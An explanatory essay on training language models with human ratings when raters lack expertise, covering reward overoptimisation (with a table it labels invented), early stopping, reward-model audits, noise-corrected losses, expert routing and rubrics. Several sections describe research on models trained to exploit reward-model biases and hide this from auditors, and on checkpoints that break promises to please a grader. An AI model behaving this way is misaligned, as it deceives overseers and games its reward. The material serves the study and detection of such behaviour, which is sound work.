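The figures below are invented. Six checkpoints have each answered the same 200 questions about drug interactions.

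| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | Raters approve | Experts judge correct | Wrong answers that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 59% | 60% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 64% | 66% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 70% | 43% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 74% | 71% | 52% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 78% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 81% | 58% | 71% |

A developer who saw only reward and approval would release checkpoint 5, which is slightly less accurate than the starting model.

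### Where to stop

Correctness peaks at checkpoint 3, with 142 right answers against 140 at checkpoint 2. If the two checkpoints differ on 30 questions, with checkpoint 3 right on 16 and checkpoint 2 right on 14, the 95% margin of error on the one-percentage-point difference is 5.4 points. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 5,800 questions, which is rarely worth the money. The drop after checkpoint 3 is much clearer. If 36 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right between checkpoints 3 and 5, correctness fell by 13 points, give or take 6.4.

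Statisticians often choose the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Here that would be checkpoint 2, the earliest checkpoint within about 2.7 points of the peak. I would also choose checkpoint 2 because raters accept fewer of its wrong answers, so users would probably catch more of them.

When the checkpoint with the best score is chosen, that score overstates its accuracy, as it does with reward models, so some questions should again be held out until the choice is made. In *Autorubric* (2026), for example, a policy's average score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The paper chose the step 25 checkpoint from ten and acknowledges that scores on the prompts used for choosing aren't independent confirmation.

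*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a training run after two consecutive declines in an independent quality score and keeping the best checkpoint so far. In the invented table, that rule would stop the run at checkpoint 5 and keep checkpoint 3. In the paper's simulation, the rule stopped 99% of overoptimising runs and 1.5% of healthy ones. When it required four declines instead of two, it almost never stopped a run. Measuring quality after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while measuring after every 30% saved less than 1%.

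The false alarm rate would probably be higher in practice. The simulated healthy runs kept improving to the end, so a decline was usually real. If quality has levelled off and the scores differ only by chance, three consecutive scores will be in falling order one time in six. Two declines in a row are therefore a reason to pause and judge more answers, then stop if the larger sample still shows a decline.

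*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a more cautious rule in simulated decision problems. The rule prevented the decline in every case, but it stopped training so early that it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Whether wrong answers have become more convincing

Rising approval can mean that the answers are better or that raters are worse at spotting the bad ones. The last column of the table helps to separate these, but raters' acceptance of wrong answers can rise even if those answers become no more convincing. Between the start and checkpoint 2, it rose from 35% to 43%. Suppose training corrected the answers to 20 of the 80 questions that the model originally got wrong, and those were the easy ones, where raters had accepted only 2 of the wrong answers. Raters had accepted 26 of the wrong answers to the other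 60 questions, which is 43%.

The fix is to count only questions that the model got wrong both times, as Wen and colleagues did. Suppose the model got 70 questions wrong both at the start and at checkpoint 5, and raters accepted 25 of the early answers and 50 of the late ones. Acceptance rose from 36% to 71% on the same questions, which is strong evidence that the later wrong answers are harder to catch. A developer who finds this should not use these raters' approval to judge any later checkpoint.

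It also helps to ask raters how confident they are. On the reading task, training the model led Wen and colleagues' raters to mark more wrong arguments as correct with complete confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the raters knew the problems were hard. Telling raters to flag answers they doubted would therefore have helped less on the reading task.

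Developers often read a few outputs themselves to see whether training has gone wrong. This catches obviously broken answers, such as endless repetition. But Wen and colleagues warn that it may fail when raters cannot judge the outputs, because developers can be misled in the same way. A developer who knows no pharmacology, for example, can judge answers to the drug question no better than a lay rater can.

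### Reviewing the highest-scoring answers

Experts should also review the answers that score highest. In the earlier example, where 1% of a model's answers were persuasive and wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain only about two of them. But the developer can use the reward model to score 20,000 answers with little compute and give the experts the top 200, nearly all of which would be persuasive and wrong. Choosing the top answers separately for each question works best, because some questions get higher scores whatever the answer.

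Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this kind of review into a measurement for best-of-n sampling, which they call tail calibration. They rank a model's answers to each question by score and express each rank as a number u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the top. Q(u) is the share of answers at that rank that are correct. The expected accuracy of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

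The factor n · u^(n−1) is the probability density of the winning answer's rank, u. It concentrates near the top as n grows, and with 64 draws, almost half the winners come from the top 1%. Suppose 70% of answers are correct at every rank below the top 1%, but only 20% are correct within it. Best-of-4 then picks a correct answer 68% of the time, and best-of-64 does so 46% of the time.

The audit statistic, tail excess, is the accuracy of the answers the reward model ranks highest minus the accuracy of all the answers. A negative value means that the top-ranked answers are less accurate on average than answers picked at random.

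Gui and colleagues first tested this on 256 answers from a Qwen model to each of 500 mathematics problems. Two control conditions changed what the reward model received. The masked control replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the shuffled control paired each answer with a different problem's question. These are the results for a reward model from the Tülu 3 project:

| What the reward model received | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 256 |
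|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Masked question and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Shuffled question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 1.0 point |

Only the 6-point loss was statistically distinguishable from zero. Masking the question removes the same information as sending the answer alone, so missing information can't fully explain the failure. The answer-only format also put the answer where a user's message normally goes, which probably caused much of the failure. Developers checking a reward model's inputs should therefore check the conversation format as well as the content. Masking the question lowered ranking accuracy by only 4 points, perhaps because a worked solution reveals most of the problem.

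The researchers then used public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per question. Tail excess, now measured on the top four answers, was negative in six of the 65 model-task pairs, and all six involved writing code. In the worst cases, best-of-32 was about 17 points less accurate than a random pick. The top-scoring wrong programs were polished, and they included documentation and surrounding explanation more often than other wrong programs.

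To test a remedy, they used half the questions to choose a limit on n wherever tail excess was negative, and the other half to measure the benefit. The limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as tail excess at predicting where a limit would help, but tail excess also indicates which values of n are risky.

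When a reward model called Eurus ranked programs written by a Llama model, its top choices were 13 points more accurate than average, but when it ranked programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, they were 12.7 points less accurate than average. A reward model can therefore be safe with one policy and harmful with another, so audits need to be repeated as training changes the policy. A pool of 32 answers also can't show that best-of-1,000 is safe, because it provides almost no information about the top 0.1%. All these tasks had automatic checks for correctness, whereas experts would have to judge the answers to drug questions.

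### A control run with shuffled labels

Another control is to randomize the raters' labels and train the policy again. For each pair in the preference data, a coin toss decides which answer counts as preferred, while the prompts, answers and training settings stay the same. Any gain that remains needed no information from the raters. Some Qwen models, for example, improved when trained with random rewards.

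Suppose a model starts at 60% on the expert audit and reaches 70% after training on the real labels. Four runs with differently shuffled labels reach 66%, 63%, 67% and 64%, an average of 65%. The best estimate is that the raters' judgements contributed five of the ten points. But the shuffled runs vary, and if runs on the real labels vary as much, the 95% margin of error on those five points is about 6.5 points. The developer would need to repeat the run on the real labels before concluding that the raters had helped.

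Several shuffles are needed because any single one might happen to give the reward model a useful or harmful preference. The runs should also end at a similar KL divergence from the starting policy. This control takes a lot of compute, so a developer might run it once for each major change to the training recipe, on a smaller model if needed.

### A model built to exploit its reward model

Expert review shows whether a policy's answers are wrong, but not why it gives them. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find the reason. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so.

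The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and paper abstracts, that described 52 fictional reward-model biases. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it began exploiting the other five as well, although this stage of training had never rewarded them. It also exploited new biases described only in a news article in the prompt. The model had therefore learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained to exploit. Further training taught it not to reveal this when questioned.

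Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace a particular odd behaviour to the reward-model biases and list more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | Found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
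| 4 | Could only send prompts and read answers | No | Over 70 |

The hours measure how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional biases. All three successful teams discovered this by finding the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01% of the general training text they received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which internal features became active. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer as if the model were planning what to leave out, and the model's continuations mentioned reward models. The team then searched the data for such terms.

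The success of three out of four teams is weaker evidence than it sounds. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after one member found the documents in 90 minutes. The researchers later discovered that an ordinary text search using Team 1's sentence, with no access to the model, would have ranked one of the documents 20th. Team 4 had less access, but it also consisted of outside researchers, so its failure may partly reflect the difference in people. Still, it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, which should worry anyone who has to judge a model from its answers alone.

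*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) describes a public version of the model, built from Llama 3.3 70B with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Like the original, it exploited biases that were left out of this training. An automated questioner could get it to admit this before the concealment training, but almost never afterwards. Two prompting methods that had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts also failed on the replica after that training. One internal feature was active when the replica exploited various biases, but no auditing teams took part, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed it. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims to the replica and the ordinary Llama model, and concluded that such self-reports contain too many errors for real audits.

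The game shows that auditors can find learned exploitation when they have the training data and know there is something to find. It can't show how often they would find exploitation that nobody planted. Documents in this model's training data explicitly described the biases, but no document will state that raters who know no pharmacology prefer reassurance. The faults were also easy to see. Anyone can spot chocolate in a lasagne recipe, but only someone who knows about the enzyme will spot the fault in answer B.

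The way researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easily auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies about 31% on models that had learned from demonstrations. Ordinary RLHF rewards behaviour rather than describing it, so the lower figure may be the better guide to auditing RLHF models. Some of the test models don't reliably show the behaviour they were built to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench, and only seven showed their stated behaviour often enough to meet criteria set in advance.

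Better evidence comes from checkpoints of a real training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 before it had any safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on documents stating that the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, and another on documents stating that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. With an early checkpoint, the copy trained on the task-completion documents broke the promise 40% of the time, and the copy trained on the honesty documents 24%. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. On this task, the model's behaviour had come to depend far more on what the documents said the grader rewarded, although nobody had set out to make it follow the grader. The size of the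 trend varied across other tasks, and the run focused on capabilities, so the result may not carry over to training on human ratings.

A developer could adapt the test to the drug question by training one copy of the policy on documents stating that raters like warnings and another on documents stating that they like reassurance. If the two copies give different advice, the policy is following what it has learned about raters. If both give answer B, the policy may have learned a habit of reassuring people, and only a pharmacist's judgment would reveal the mistake.

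## Choosing a remedy when raters lack the expertise

The remedy depends on which failure the audits have found. Collecting more labels will help if raters make scattered mistakes, but if most of them wrongly believe that spacing out the doses makes simvastatin and clarithromycin safe together, more labels will only reinforce that error in the reward model. The missing knowledge then has to come from another source, such as a pharmacist, a reference book, an AI assistant or an automatic check.

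### Random errors

For random rating errors, the simplest remedy is more labels. Some should be repeat labels of the same pair, which let the developer estimate the flip rate e, the chance that a label is reversed. If one answer in each pair is clearly better and raters err independently, 58% agreement means that e is either 0.3 or 0.7, so the developer also needs a few expert labels to tell which.

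Majority votes often help less than theory predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 crowdworkers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent and the sentences equally hard, the majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters' errors must therefore have clustered on certain sentences, where extra votes help little.

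A developer can also correct the loss for the noise. The ordinary loss is L(w, l) = −log sigmoid(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the answer that the rater marked as better and l is the other one. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

L_robust(w, l) = [(1 − e) · L(w, l) − e · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a clean label would favour A. The recorded label favours A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e. Averaging the robust loss over these two cases cancels the L(B, A) terms and leaves L(A, B), the loss from a clean label. In the earlier example, where 90% of judges prefer A and 30% of labels flip, the ordinary loss shrinks the score gap from 2.20 to 0.66. With enough labels, the robust loss restores it to 2.20.

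L(l, w) equals L(w, l) plus the score gap r(w) − r(l), so the robust loss also equals

L(w, l) − [e / (1 − 2e)] · (r(w) − r(l))

This is the ordinary loss plus a bonus for widening the gap in favour of the recorded choice. The bonus's multiplier is 0.75 when e is 0.3, 4.5 when e is 0.45, and 24.5 when e is 0.49. Near 0.5, wrong labels are almost as common as right ones and each label has a large effect on the loss, so the errors cancel only over a very large number of labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². That is about 6 times as many as with clean labels when e is 0.3, 100 times at 0.45 and 2,500 times at 0.49. At exactly 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The bonus also has no upper limit, so a reward model that can memorise individual labels could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening the gaps.

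In one test, the researchers flipped 40% of the preference labels, then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ordinary DPO reached a reward of 0.88, while the robust version reached 0.99, the same as with clean labels. With a separate reward model and PPO, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94. The flips were random and the researchers had set the rate, as the correction assumes.

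Shared rating errors break that assumption. Suppose the developer sets e to 0.3, the overall error rate in the dataset where raters are right on 85% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones. On hard pairs, the correction turns the 35% of labels that favour the right answer into 12.5%, so the score gap in favour of the wrong answer roughly triples, from 0.62 to 1.95. On easy pairs, it turns 85% into 137.5%, an impossible share that no finite score gap can fit.

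Xu and colleagues estimate a flip rate for each comparison instead of using a single average. Their loss gives no weight to a label with an estimated rate of 0.5 and can reverse one with a higher rate, so in principle it could correct a shared mistake. But they estimate the rate from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is, and the model's own scores, none of which shows whether the pharmacology is right. The labels can't settle this either. If 35% of them favour answer A, that fits equally well with A being better and raters usually being wrong, or with B being better and raters usually being right.

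### Uneven expertise

If some raters know the subject, the developer can try to send them the questions. One way is to let the other raters skip questions, as Google's contractors once could. This works only if raters notice what they don't know and are willing to admit it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a code-review project at OpenAI in which programmers with a median of five years' Python experience could decline any task. They declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. Yet the researchers found that they sometimes lacked the knowledge they needed, for example of a particular Python library.

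Pay can encourage raters to skip questions they are unsure about. Suppose they earn 10 cents for each correct answer on hidden test questions, lose 20 cents for each wrong one, and get nothing for skipping. They do best to answer only when they are more than two-thirds sure. This relies on raters' confidence tracking their accuracy, which it did not do when Shekar and colleagues asked lay people to tell doctors' answers from an AI's.

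The alternative is for the developer to choose the rater. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that standard RLHF treats all feedback as equally reliable, although reliability depends on both the rater and the question. They model a rater's choice as

P(rater prefers A) = sigmoid(s · (r(A) − r(B)))

where s is the rater's skill on that comparison. A rater with an s of zero guesses, and a higher s makes the better option more likely to win.

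Researchers trained two simulated machines using four simulated raters, each with a different speciality. Sending each comparison to the most skilled rater instead of a random one raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task. Some comparisons fell between specialities, so no rater could judge them well. To avoid such comparisons, the researchers tried choosing pairs of similar behaviours, which improved results on the walking task but worsened them on the balancing task.

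The algorithm knew every rater's skill in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with real people. Their formula also never makes s negative, so even the worst rater guesses at random rather than being reliably wrong. The experiment shows how much good routing could help, but not how to find the right rater. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a related adjustment to the Bradley-Terry formula, based on how well a rater's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. It reports preference models that give more weight to factual accuracy.

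Other systems divide labelling between people and AI judges. HyPER, from the researchers who made the MultiPref dataset, predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks a mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER was tested on reward models and best-of-n sampling, which left open whether the benefit carries over to DPO or reinforcement learning. A developer could use the same idea to divide work between lay raters and experts, as long as the test of the reward models doesn't rely on lay judgement.

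Jain and colleagues used either an AI fact-checker's verdict or a crowd's verdict on each sentence, depending on the AI's confidence, which they measured by how often 50 runs gave the same verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences. On the 280 it was least sure of, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's verdicts for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, though the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which cut-offs worked best. By these figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about, which never reached a person.

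A developer can also keep every label and give more weight to better raters. *REALM* does this during supervised fine-tuning by estimating a reliability b for each rater. It treats each label as the model's own prediction with probability b and as a random guess otherwise. On Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment, the method raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. The researchers had kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, which favours a method that separates good raters from bad. All the tests were classification tasks, so how well the method would work on preference labels is unknown.

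REALM estimates rater skill least well when labels have only two values, as preference labels do. On a two-choice task, it gave a rater who was right 90% of the time a skill estimate (b) of 0.28, although its formula implies about 0.8. Even so, when that rater was outnumbered by two who were wrong 90% of the time, the largest model reached 76% accuracy with REALM, against 26% with ordinary training. Presumably the model already favored many of the right answers, so REALM gave more weight to the rater who agreed with it, which helps only where the starting model is already right.

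In the same paper's simulations, Dawid-Skene, a 1979 method that estimates skill from the pattern of agreement among raters, did worse than ignoring skill when there were one good rater and two bad ones. Suppose a pharmacist is right about drug interactions 95% of the time, and four lay raters are each right 30% of the time. The pharmacist agrees with any one of them 32% of the time, while two lay raters agree with each other 58% of the time, so the pharmacist looks like the worst of the five when judged by agreement. A method that starts from the majority vote would probably estimate that the lay raters are 70% accurate and the pharmacist 5%, which fits the labels exactly as well as the true accuracies do. It would then count the pharmacist's vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

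To avoid this, the developer can hide some questions with known expert answers in each rater's queue. On 20 drug questions, the pharmacist should get about 19 right and each lay rater about 6. These questions shouldn't come from the expert audit set, which has to stay out of training decisions. Each rater also needs a separate score for each subject.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to label 1,000 pairs, 700 easy and 300 hard. Lay raters are right 85% of the time on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, while experts are right 90% of the time on both. A lay label costs $0.50, within the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build open reward models, reports for its own annotators. An expert label costs $10, an assumed price for ten minutes' work at $60 an hour. Errors are independent within each group of pairs.

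| Plan | Cost | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 19 lay labels per pair | $9,500 | 73% |
| One expert label per pair | $10,000 | 90% |
| Five lay labels per easy pair, one expert label per hard pair | $4,750 | 95% |
| The same, with some pairs misrouted | $4,825 | 91% |

The first plan gets nearly all the easy pairs right but only 9% of the hard ones. Although the last plan sends a fifth of the hard pairs to lay raters and a tenth of the easy ones to experts, it beats using experts alone and costs half as much.

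These costs don't include finding out which pairs are hard. Having three experts label each pair in a 400-pair audit set would cost $12,000 at the same rate, more than the whole labelling budget. Routing therefore makes more sense for a dataset of 100,000 pairs than for one of 1,000.

If lay errors are random, many cheap labels can be better value than a few expert ones. Under the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, 16 labels from raters who are right 60% of the time match one from an expert who is right 90% of the time. Twenty lay labels cost as much as one expert label here, so the lay labels are slightly better value. If the lay raters are right 55% of the time, matching the expert takes 64 labels, and the expert is much cheaper. If they are right less than 50% of the time, their labels do harm even if they are free.

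Data quality also mattered more than quantity in Skywork's own project. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data barely improved the reward model, while adding pairs that had passed the project's curation improved it steadily.

### Helping raters judge

Sometimes a rater could judge an answer with the right help. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To test the critiques against known faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes per task. It also invented more bugs than they did. Reviewers who worked from its critiques wrote more complete reviews than unaided reviewers and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

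The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, people who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater did so for 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison favours the critic somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some people may have lowered ratings for faults that didn't exist.

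These results are from 2024, and newer models would presumably find more real bugs. But McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that critics might introduce new consistent biases into the labels.

A persuasive critique may lead raters to stop thinking for themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given an answer with a convincing explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different groups of crowdworkers different parts of their AI fact-checker's output on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

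Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the AI's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a statistically significant gain. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

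The combined system of AI and human verdicts was right 91.3% of the time when raters saw quotations and 89.3% when they did not. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, single unaided ratings of the full set were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. A developer should therefore try training the raters before building them an assistant, and retest any assistant as the raters improve.

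Checking a simple fact mostly means finding a relevant quotation. That is a much smaller part of checking a claim in a specialist subject, and skilled outsiders got most of the GPQA questions wrong even with web access. Decomposition can help by splitting a judgement into parts that a layperson can look up. For the drug question, these might be whether clarithromycin blocks a certain enzyme, whether that enzyme clears simvastatin, whether a build-up of simvastatin harms muscle, and whether spacing the doses prevents it. If a rater has a 95% chance of getting each part right, the chance of getting all four right is 81%. Someone also has to choose the right questions, and a layperson probably wouldn't think to ask about the enzyme.

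In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues tried a single-round version, with one set of evidence and reasoning for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". It neither helped nor hurt raters, but they did significantly better with quotations alone. The raters may have ignored both sides. A longer debate with rebuttals might work better, and earlier studies found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

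All of these methods become less useful if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the policy, which is quite likely if both come from the same base model. Suppose the policy gives 100 wrong answers, and the assistant would make the same mistake in 60 of them. Unaided raters catch 30% of both the shared mistakes and the other 40. With the assistant's help, they catch 36 of the other 40 but only 6 of the 60 shared mistakes. The total caught rises from 30 to 42, so the assistant looks useful, but the number of shared mistakes that raters miss also rises, from 42 to 54, and training would then favour those mistakes more strongly. A developer can check for this by showing the assistant wrong answers from the expert audit set and counting how many it approves.

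### Work that can be checked

An automatic check removes the rater's judgement from each label, though a person still has to decide what to check. In the 2025 experiments with Qwen, only correct rewards reliably helped on problems that the model couldn't have memorised. However, a policy can exploit any gap in a checker, as one did when the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python".

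Software tests measure behaviour only on the inputs they include. A program that fails on 1% of inputs still has about an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests. Tests also don't measure whether the code is readable or secure unless someone writes tests for those properties.

Formal proofs cover every input, because a proof checker verifies each logical step. But they establish only the statement someone wrote down. If the statement is that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

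For medical or legal advice, experts can write a rubric or a reference answer. A pharmacist's rubric can be used to score every answer the policy gives to a question throughout training, while a preference label covers only one pair of answers. Half an hour of the pharmacist's time may therefore be more useful spent on a rubric than on three comparisons. The rubric for the drug question might give credit for telling the patient not to combine the drugs, explaining the build-up and suggesting a call to the prescriber. An answer that did all three but also called spacing the doses a reasonable alternative would get full marks unless the pharmacist had anticipated that advice and penalized it in the rubric.

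*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage. Four language models answered the questions from sets of retrieved passages, some of which left out the supporting one. An AI judge assessed whether each response attempted an answer, and whether that answer was supported by the passages, matched the reference and was complete. When the supporting passage was missing, a response that declined to answer was preferred to one that tried. The 100 questions produced 1,220 preference pairs.

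The best training mixture combined these pairs with general ones and balanced the lengths of the answers. It improved a model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by up to 25.6 points. Accuracy also rose by 16.2 points on a test about American housing law, so some of the skill carried over. However, the same AI judge had labelled the legal test pairs, so its misreadings of the law would count as correct. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs using other AI judges' labels, the preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of them, but AI judges can share a misreading.

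In the medical study described earlier, a stronger AI judge applied the rubric more accurately but couldn't make up for criteria that rewarded the wrong things. Developers who use rubrics should therefore have experts compare some whole answers without using a rubric.

### Using comparisons to improve the examples

Most models learn to imitate example answers before RLHF begins. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue that when raters are unreliable, their comparisons are better used to correct those examples than to train the policy directly.

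Researchers used small models to stand in for unreliable people. In one set-up, a model with 2 billion parameters wrote example answers for a model with 7 billion to imitate, then compared the larger model's outputs. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The larger models outperformed the examples they imitated, but direct preference optimization (DPO) on the small models' comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made them worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did help when the comparisons always picked the better answer.

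Their alternative, iterative label refinement, splits the examples into two halves and trains a separate model on each. Each model writes new answers to the questions in the other half, so it can't just repeat memorised answers. Raters compare each new answer with the existing one, and the one they prefer stays in the dataset. At most 15% of the examples change in each round. A fresh model then trains on the improved set, and the process repeats. In all four set-ups with small models as raters, this produced larger gains than DPO. Replacing examples without any comparisons made performance worse, so even unreliable judgements helped.

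Rater mistakes probably do less harm in refinement than in DPO, because a wrong choice puts one bad example into the dataset, whereas DPO can keep pushing the policy towards whatever feature misled the raters. Ye and colleagues say that the data improves as long as raters choose the better answer more than half the time. This holds exactly only if the old and new answers are equally likely to be better. If the old answer is better in 60% of the pairs, raters who are right 55% of the time will make the data worse. On drug questions where raters are right 35% of the time, refinement would probably replace good examples with bad ones.

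Ye and colleagues also tested the method with people. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. As judged by GPT-4o, refinement improved the model quickly over two rounds, while DPO improved it slowly or levelled off, depending on the strength of its KL penalty. On these ordinary instructions, the workers lacked time rather than expertise, and the researchers suspect that the comparisons were still fairly easy. They compared refinement only with DPO, so the results may not hold for RLHF with a separate reward model.

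### Limiting the optimisation

When there is no better source of judgement yet, the developer can at least optimise less. In the first example of the drug question, the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores B 0.85 higher. Raising the KL coefficient β from 1 to 10 lowers the optimal policy's share of B from 70% to 52%. No value of β brings the share below the original 50%, because the reward model still scores B higher.

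A strong penalty also prevents useful changes. On the mathematics task, Ye and colleagues found that a weaker penalty gave better results when the comparisons were correct. With unreliable comparisons, DPO improved the model only within a narrow range of penalties. These were strong enough to prevent overoptimisation, but they also kept the model from unlearning mistakes it had learned from its examples.

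Early stopping has a similar trade-off, and finding the stopping point requires expert judgements. In the invented training run described earlier, the sensible place to stop was checkpoint 2, where 30% of the answers to drug questions were still wrong.

A reward-model ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training samples. The developer optimises their average score, or the lowest of their scores, so that an answer can't win just because one model overrates it. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and each model's error is the sum of a shared part with a variance of 1 and an independent part with a variance of 3. Then 20% of the gain in one model's score is real under the normal model used earlier. Averaging five models raises this to 38%, and averaging more can't raise it above 50%.

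The raters' shared errors are common to every reward model in an ensemble. If five reward models learn from labels that favour answer B, all five will probably score B higher, and taking the lowest score won't change the ranking. Disagreement within an ensemble can show where new labels would help, and the training algorithm that Daniels-Koch and Freedman used already chose comparisons this way. But if the five models agree on B, the developer will get no warning about the drug question.

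| Diagnosis | Remedy | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rating errors | More labels, or a noise-corrected loss | The number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)² | Useless near a 50% flip rate, and can enlarge shared errors |
| Some raters know the subject | Skipping, routing, or weighting by skill | Hidden test questions with expert answers, in each subject | Raters may not notice their own ignorance, and agreement can favour a mistaken majority |
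| Few or no raters know the subject | Expert labels, rubrics or reference answers | The highest price per judgement | Experts disagree, and rubrics leave things out |
| Raters could judge with more information | Quotations, critiques or decomposition | Building the assistant and retesting it as raters improve | Raters may defer to the assistant, which may share the policy's mistakes |
| A program can check the answer | Tests or formal proofs | Writing the tests or the formal statement | Anything they don't cover goes unmeasured |
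| Comparisons are too unreliable for preference training, but still better than chance | Iterative label refinement | Retraining the model every round | Makes the examples worse where raters are usually wrong |
| No better judgement is available yet | Early stopping, a stronger KL penalty or an ensemble | Lost improvement, expert audits or extra reward models | The shared error remains in the reward |
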